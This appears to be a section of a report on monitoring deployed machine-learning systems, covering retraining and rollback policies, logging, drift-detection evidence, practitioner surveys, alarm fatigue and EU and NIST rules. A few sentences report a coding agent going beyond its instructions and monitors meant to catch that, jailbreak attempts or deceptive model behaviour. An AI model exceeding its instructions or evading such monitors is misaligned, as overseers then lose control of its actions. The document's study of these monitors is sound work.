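When Abdelkader and colleagues asked what to do if a model starts to deviate from normal behaviour, 21 of the 30 respondents chose manual or automatic retraining. Seventeen chose alerts, 16 chose more monitoring and log analysis, and one wrote that the team should undo the change. Rollback does not seem to have been a listed option, so its low count is weak evidence of how popular it is.

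Meta's engineers found that a model that retrains on broken features learns the broken values. Retraining can also fit a model to temporary events. In a focus group held by Leest and colleagues, one team described temporary events that affected its training data. The retrained model adapted to them, and its performance fell when the pattern disappeared. The card company could make the same mistake if it retrains after a week of holiday spending.

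Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested a more cautious policy called RAR, which retrains only under three conditions:

- A drift detector has raised an alarm.
- At least 70% of the labels in the training window have arrived.
- The model's accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount.

If there is an alarm but another condition fails, RAR alerts a person and keeps the current model. A retrained model first handles 20% of cases, then all of them, while the old model runs in the background for comparison. RAR restores the old model if the new one is clearly less accurate, does worse than always predicting the most common class, or receives corrupted inputs. To keep the new model permanently, RAR counts the cases that only one of the models gets right:

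z = (only the new model is right − only the old model is right) / √(sum of both counts)

The new model stays if z is at least 1. With counts of 60 and 40, z is 20/10 = 2, so the new model stays. With counts of 52 and 48, z is 4/10 = 0.4, so the old model returns.

The researchers compared RAR with simpler policies on 13 data streams, scoring each policy by its correct predictions minus a penalty for its actions. Contrary to their expectation, RAR did not match or beat the simpler policies on every stream. When the penalty for one retraining equaled one wrong prediction, retraining at every alarm or at regular intervals scored best or tied for best on every stream. Removing the canary stages, and with them the possibility of a rollback, raised RAR's score on 11 of the 13 streams. RAR clearly beat both retraining policies and doing nothing on only four streams, and only within a range of higher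 retraining penalties. On one stream of forest data, that range was about 146 to 1,706 wrong predictions per retraining.

RAR also did badly in a test of its main purpose, scoring about 301,500 on a stream with subtly corrupted data, compared with 327,300 for retraining at every alarm. One reason is that RAR does not wait for all the labels, so its new models learn from fewer cases. When a short period of corruption came just before a real concept shift, RAR scored 31,300, slightly better than retraining at every alarm (31,093) but worse than regular retraining (31,687).

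These results are a good argument against adding elaborate gates where retraining is cheap and mistakes are minor. They are less informative about fraud, because the scores count all wrong predictions equally and labels arrived after only 800 cases. The length of the delay matters a great deal for RAR, which waits for labels three times:

time to adapt ≈ (label delay + collecting training cases) + (label delay + first canary stage) + (label delay + second canary stage)

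With a 60-day delay, the three waits alone take 180 days, and thieves may have changed their methods again by then. The card company would do better to check the inputs before it retrains, phone a sample of cardholders to get labels early, and keep the old version available.

### What to log to find a cause

An alarm about the share of blocked payments could come from a wave of fraud, a broken feature, a new model version or a change in the blocking threshold. To tell these apart, the company needs a record of each payment with:

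- an identifier that every component uses, and the time
- the exact feature values that the model received
- the versions of the model, feature code, decision rules and serving software, and the server used
- the model's score, each detector's score and the final decision, including any fallback
- the label and the date it arrived

A model that processes a million payments a day, using 300 features of eight bytes each, takes in about 2.4 gigabytes of feature values daily. Keeping them until the labels arrive takes about 144 gigabytes, which is affordable. An agent's record also needs the prompt version, the tool calls with their arguments and results, the permission checks and any human approvals. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* adds that the logs can leak private data, so teams have to remove sensitive details and restrict access.

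Teams already collect much of this information but rarely connect it. In five of the seven focus groups that Leest and colleagues held, participants tracked statistics on the features that reached the model. In four, they tracked the final decisions, and in four, they tracked outcomes such as sales or customer satisfaction. One participant said their team recorded every configuration version but did not automatically match version changes with sudden shifts in the data. Plotting release times on the same chart as the alarms would be an easy improvement.

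Participants in only two sessions had a map of how data flowed from the source tables to the features. In one session, engineers used the map to see where the number of samples dropped and quickly found the filter responsible. A team without such a map spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing an increase in false positives to a change in its configuration for loading source data. The fault had passed through several stages before anyone noticed it.

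Comparing groups can also help locate a cause. In one incident, predictions shifted for every group of customers, with more false positives in some and more missed cases in others. A local holiday would probably have affected only some groups, so the pattern suggested an internal fault. The team eventually traced the shift to an outage in another system that the model depended on.

Data engineers usually test the source tables, machine learning engineers watch the features and predictions, and business analysts watch the decisions. A fault can therefore start in one team's area and trigger an alarm in another's. Participants in one session described a change to the decision rules that was technically valid but led to wrong actions. Monitoring the model's statistics would not have revealed the error, because the model had not changed.

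Suppose that the share of blocked payments jumps at 10:00, an hour after version 8 takes over all traffic. According to the logs, the median amount rose a hundredfold at 9:58, the same minute the gateway team released new software. Restoring version 7 would not help, because it would receive the same wrong amounts. The card company should send payments to a fallback that does not use the amount until the gateway team has fixed the feed. Naveed and colleagues recommend testing monitoring systems with deliberate faults of this kind. The company could change some amounts to cents in a shadow deployment and measure how long the right team takes to receive the alarm and find the cause.

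## Evidence that detectors improve robustness and trust

Planting faults would show the card company whether its detectors work in its own system. It would not show that they make the fraud model more robust or give customers a good reason to trust it. Four different claims are easy to confuse:

| Claim | What would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A detector spots failures in a test | Detection and false alarm rates on cases with known answers | Many experiments |
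| It spots failures in live use | Alarms compared with failures that people later confirm | A few live studies |
| People act on it in time | The time from the start of a failure to its repair | Surveys and incident reports |
| Users are better off | Fewer losses or errors than in a similar system without the detector | Few measurements, and some vendors' claims |

Each claim can be true while the next is false. Suppose a detector catches 80% of planted faults, and the fraud model has 20 harmful failures in a year. Real failures are less obvious than planted ones, so the detector catches only 12 of the 20. Engineers respond to six of these before most of the damage is done, and the response works in five cases. The company then avoids most of the harm from only a quarter of its failures.

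### What published evaluations measure

Naveed and colleagues checked how the sources in their review had evaluated their methods. Sixteen of the 94 sources report practices and problems rather than a method. The other 78 present an approach or a tool:

| Evaluation | Academic sources | Grey literature | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only claims about use in production | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Stored data or a controlled user study | 13 | 11 | 24 |
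| Live production | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 24 | 54 | 78 |

A third of the academic sources report a live evaluation, compared with one of the 54 grey literature sources (preprints, company blogs and product websites). Industry teams ran six of the nine live evaluations, and academic teams ran the other three. The nine include tests of AlerTiger, which monitors the health of models at LinkedIn, and of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect attempts to get around a language model's safety rules.

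The review counts the live evaluations but doesn't compare their detection rates, so it doesn't show how well detectors work in production. Some companies have published their own figures. Meta reduced the false positive rate of its release checks from 12.1% to 2.7%. Anthropic's check on its coding agent wrongly blocked 0.4% of staff members' real tool calls and missed nine (17%) of only 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. Misses are harder to count than false alarms because they leave no alarm for a team to review.

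Evidence on generative AI is even weaker. Of the 50 sources that cover it, 46 are grey literature, including 33 product websites. Coralogix claims that more than 4,000 teams use its product, and Superwise claims to have monitored over 10 billion model outputs. These figures measure adoption rather than accuracy. Sentry's claim that incidents are resolved 20 to 30% faster is more relevant to buyers, but the review lists it among the claims without a formal evaluation.

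These counts are of publications and don't measure how well the detectors work. A vendor may have tested its product privately, and a detector without a published evaluation may work well. The two researchers who extracted the data worked on separate sources, so a few sources could be in the wrong row, but that would not change the overall pattern.

### Evidence from medical images

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested three drift detectors on a real change in hospital data, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group before and after COVID-19 arrived. The researchers used a neural network to look for 14 conditions in each image and tracked its average AUROC. One detector ran on compressed versions of the images, one on the network's outputs and one on both.

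The AUROC hardly changed during the first wave of COVID-19, but the combined detector found the change in the images after a delay. Kore and colleagues rightly conclude that tracking performance alone is a poor way to detect drift. However, because the shift did not lower the measured performance, a team that wants alarms only for harmful shifts could reasonably call this a false alarm.

However, the stable average does not prove that the shift was harmless. It covers only the 14 conditions, so it would not fall if the network missed a disease outside that list. An average can also hide changes in single conditions. When the researchers changed the mix of hospital sites, the average scores moved by less than 3%, but the scores for some conditions moved more. The alarm is not conclusive either, because the researchers repeated the test over time without correcting for the number of tests.

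The detectors needed a lot of data. With samples of 500 images, the combined detector missed every increase in the share of male patients that the researchers tested. With 4,000 images, it detected an increase of 40%. A hospital that takes 50 chest X-rays a day would need 80 days to collect that many. Sensitivity also varied between groups of patients. The detector found a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase in patients aged 65 or over, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

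*An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that checks X-rays of feeding tubes. The researchers trained versions of it on narrow groups of images, such as those of patients aged 62 to 76, then switched to images from other age groups, other manufacturers' equipment or the emergency department. The model's AUROC fell in every case. The detector clearly flagged the changes in age and manufacturer but barely flagged the change of department. Training on such narrow groups makes a large drop more likely, so this is not evidence that most shifts in a hospital are harmful.

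*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* uses a method from factory quality control that tracks a daily measurement and raises an alarm when it leaves its normal range. In a simulation of two months of monitoring at 100 images a day, the method detected switches from adults' to children's X-rays, from chest X-rays to other kinds, and from one public collection to another. A slow change in a hospital's patients would be harder to detect than these large changes.

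All three studies used stored images, so nobody had to decide how to respond to an alarm while patients were waiting. The studies support the claim that detectors can find changes in medical data, but they don't show that patients benefit. Naveed and colleagues also cite a 2024 review of clinical AI monitoring that found little empirical evidence or practical guidance.

### How quickly people respond

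Descriptions of monitoring tools often assume that someone will respond quickly to an alert. In an example from *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021), an operator receives an alert that the data has the wrong number of columns, realises that another service has changed how it encodes a feature, and restores the previous deployment. The example illustrates how an alarm should lead to a repair, but it isn't evidence of how often alarms lead to repairs in practice.

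The survey of 91 practitioners in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* gives some idea of actual response times. It asked how long people take to identify and fix a problem in a running system:

| Time to identify and fix a problem | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Less than a day | 16% |
| 1 to 2 days | 44% |
| 3 to 5 days | 23% |
| One week | 4% |
| More than a week | 12% |

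About 40% therefore need at least three days, during which the card company would process three million payments. These are people's own estimates, and they leave out failures that nobody noticed. They also combine the time spent on detection and repair, so a better detector might shorten the total a lot or hardly at all.

Seventy percent of respondents had encountered problems in deployed systems. Poor model performance made up 38% of the problems they described, slow responses 25% and infrastructure faults 14%. Security, privacy and fairness violations together made up 19%.

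Most respondents (77%) monitor their systems. Of all respondents, 47% use automated monitoring, 19% monitor manually, and 9% rely on users' feedback. The paper cites an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which found that most models in production are not monitored. Both results can be true, because a person who monitors one model may leave others unmonitored.

In the survey, about 75% of respondents who monitor their systems had encountered problems, compared with roughly half of those who don't. Monitoring probably reveals problems that would otherwise go unnoticed, but teams may also start monitoring because they have had problems, and the survey data can't distinguish between these explanations. A company should not judge a detector by whether the number of reported failures falls, since a good detector may raise that number at first.

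About a third of the participants described obstacles to monitoring. Extra work and cost accounted for 40% of the obstacles, setting up monitors for 31%, connecting them to existing systems for 21%, and missing or poor data for 8%. When asked what they would improve, respondents most often chose automatic setup of monitors (19% of choices) and better performance monitoring (18%). Explanations of a problem's cause came last at 7%. This is surprising because finding the cause is the challenge reported most often in the review by Naveed and colleagues.

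The sample may explain some of these results. The researchers recruited 63 participants through social media and direct messages and 28 through a paid survey service. More than half had at most three years' experience with machine learning systems, and 35% lived in Pakistan. The figures help identify common problems, but other groups of engineers could give quite different percentages.

### Too many alarms and too few

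Survey respondents said false alarms caused extra work and *alarm fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to alarms because so many are false. Fifteen sources reviewed by Naveed and colleagues report problems with alert quality or thresholds. Engineers at Meta silenced alerts about missing data because so few mattered.

Alarm fatigue can make a more sensitive detector less useful. Suppose one detector catches 90% of failures but raises so many false alarms that engineers investigate only 40% of its alerts. If they cannot tell in advance which alerts are real, they investigate 36% of failures. If a stricter detector catches 70% of failures and engineers investigate 90% of its alerts, they investigate 63% of failures. A team should therefore measure the share of alerts that engineers investigate as well as the share of failures the detector catches.

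A lack of alarms can cause the opposite problem, false reassurance. Suppose 5% of weeks contain a harmful failure, and a detector catches 60% of them and raises a false alarm in 5% of healthy weeks. After a week without an alarm, the chance that there was a failure falls from 5% to 2.2%. But if the failures are concept shifts and the detector catches only 10% of them, the chance falls only to 4.7%, even though the dashboard looks the same. This is a practical concern because concept shift is monitored in only two of the 94 sources in the review.

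People may also overestimate how much their detectors cover. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, a workshop participant warned that organisations with too few AI experts could have "blind spots and overconfidence". A dashboard could reduce this risk by showing, next to each detector, when the team last tested it with planted faults and what share it caught.

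Users' complaints can reveal failures that detectors miss, as they did in Anthropic's incidents. However, another participant told Rao and colleagues that people are likely to ignore automatic requests for feedback, or to respond only if unhappy. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a model is working.

### Do warnings help people rely on a model appropriately?

A warning should make people more sceptical of wrong outputs without making them reject too many correct ones. Suppose that an analyst receives 1,000 recommendations from the fraud model, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong:

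| | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|
| Without warnings | 855 | 35 |
| With warnings | 760 | 20 |

With warnings, the analyst follows 15 fewer wrong recommendations but also checks 95 more right ones herself. If her checks are always correct, the only drawback is the time the extra checks take. If she is wrong in one check out of five, she avoids 12 mistakes but makes 19 new ones, so the warnings make her decisions worse overall.

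In Anthropic's experiment with its coding agent, paid testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands, so asking for human approval can be a weak safeguard. The experiment compared people against a detector, but it did not test whether people make better decisions when a detector warns them.

The review by Naveed and colleagues includes only two user studies, both testing monitoring tools with practitioners. Such studies can show whether engineers find a tool useful, but not whether a customer or doctor relies on a model more appropriately. The card company could test this with its own analysts. It could show warnings to a randomly chosen half of them, include some payments with known labels, and compare how often each half follows the model's right and wrong recommendations on those payments.

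To measure whether detectors leave customers better off, a company with many models could run the same detectors on all of them but send the alarms to engineers for only a random half. For the other half, it would only log the alarms. The company could then compare the length of failures and the resulting losses between the two halves. It should exclude models whose failures could seriously hurt people. Responding to alarms may not help, because a response can do more harm than the failure. In simulations by Vaquet and Hinder, for instance, resetting a model after every drift alarm often increased its error rate.

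### What official bodies ask for

Rao and colleagues wrote their report, also known as NIST AI 800-4, after three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It documents problems and imposes no duties. It divides monitoring into six categories:

| Category | Question | A gap or barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Detecting drift and worse performance |
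| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered over many components |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent and of high quality for people? | Little research on how people and AI systems influence each other |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Detecting deceptive behaviour by a model |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Complex and changing policies |
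| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | No agreed measures of benefit to people |

Drift tests and accuracy estimates belong mainly to the first category, tests for serving faults to the second, and attack detectors to the fourth. Evidence that people rely on a model appropriately would belong to the third. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers' content, and Rao and colleagues suggest this may be because researchers have neglected the subject.

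Some problems affect all six categories. Practitioners lack trusted standards for monitoring methods, and a method that suits one application may not suit another. Organisations have few incentives to share information about incidents. Monitoring also costs money and needs skilled staff. Participants also asked how often to monitor and how to combine automated checks with human ones.

Chapter IX of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out *post-market monitoring*, which means collecting and reviewing experience from a system's use to find out whether it needs immediate corrective or preventive action. Providers must base this monitoring on a written plan, which forms part of the system's technical documentation. The Act's definition of post-market monitoring does not set a minimum detection rate or a maximum delay, so a company could have a plan without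 showing that its detectors work.

The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act partly because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, the main dates are now:

| Systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
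| High-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

There is some doubt about when the monitoring duties start for the second group. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks new technology rules, lists the duties to monitor systems and report serious incidents as applying to some Annex I products since 2 August 2026. This may be because these duties are in a separate chapter from the main requirements for high-risk systems. A company that makes such products should check the amended law instead of assuming that it has until 2028.

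Companies also have little official guidance on what a good monitoring plan contains. By October 2026, the EU had published only one of the planned technical standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for Annex III systems apply, to issue guidance with a template for the plan.
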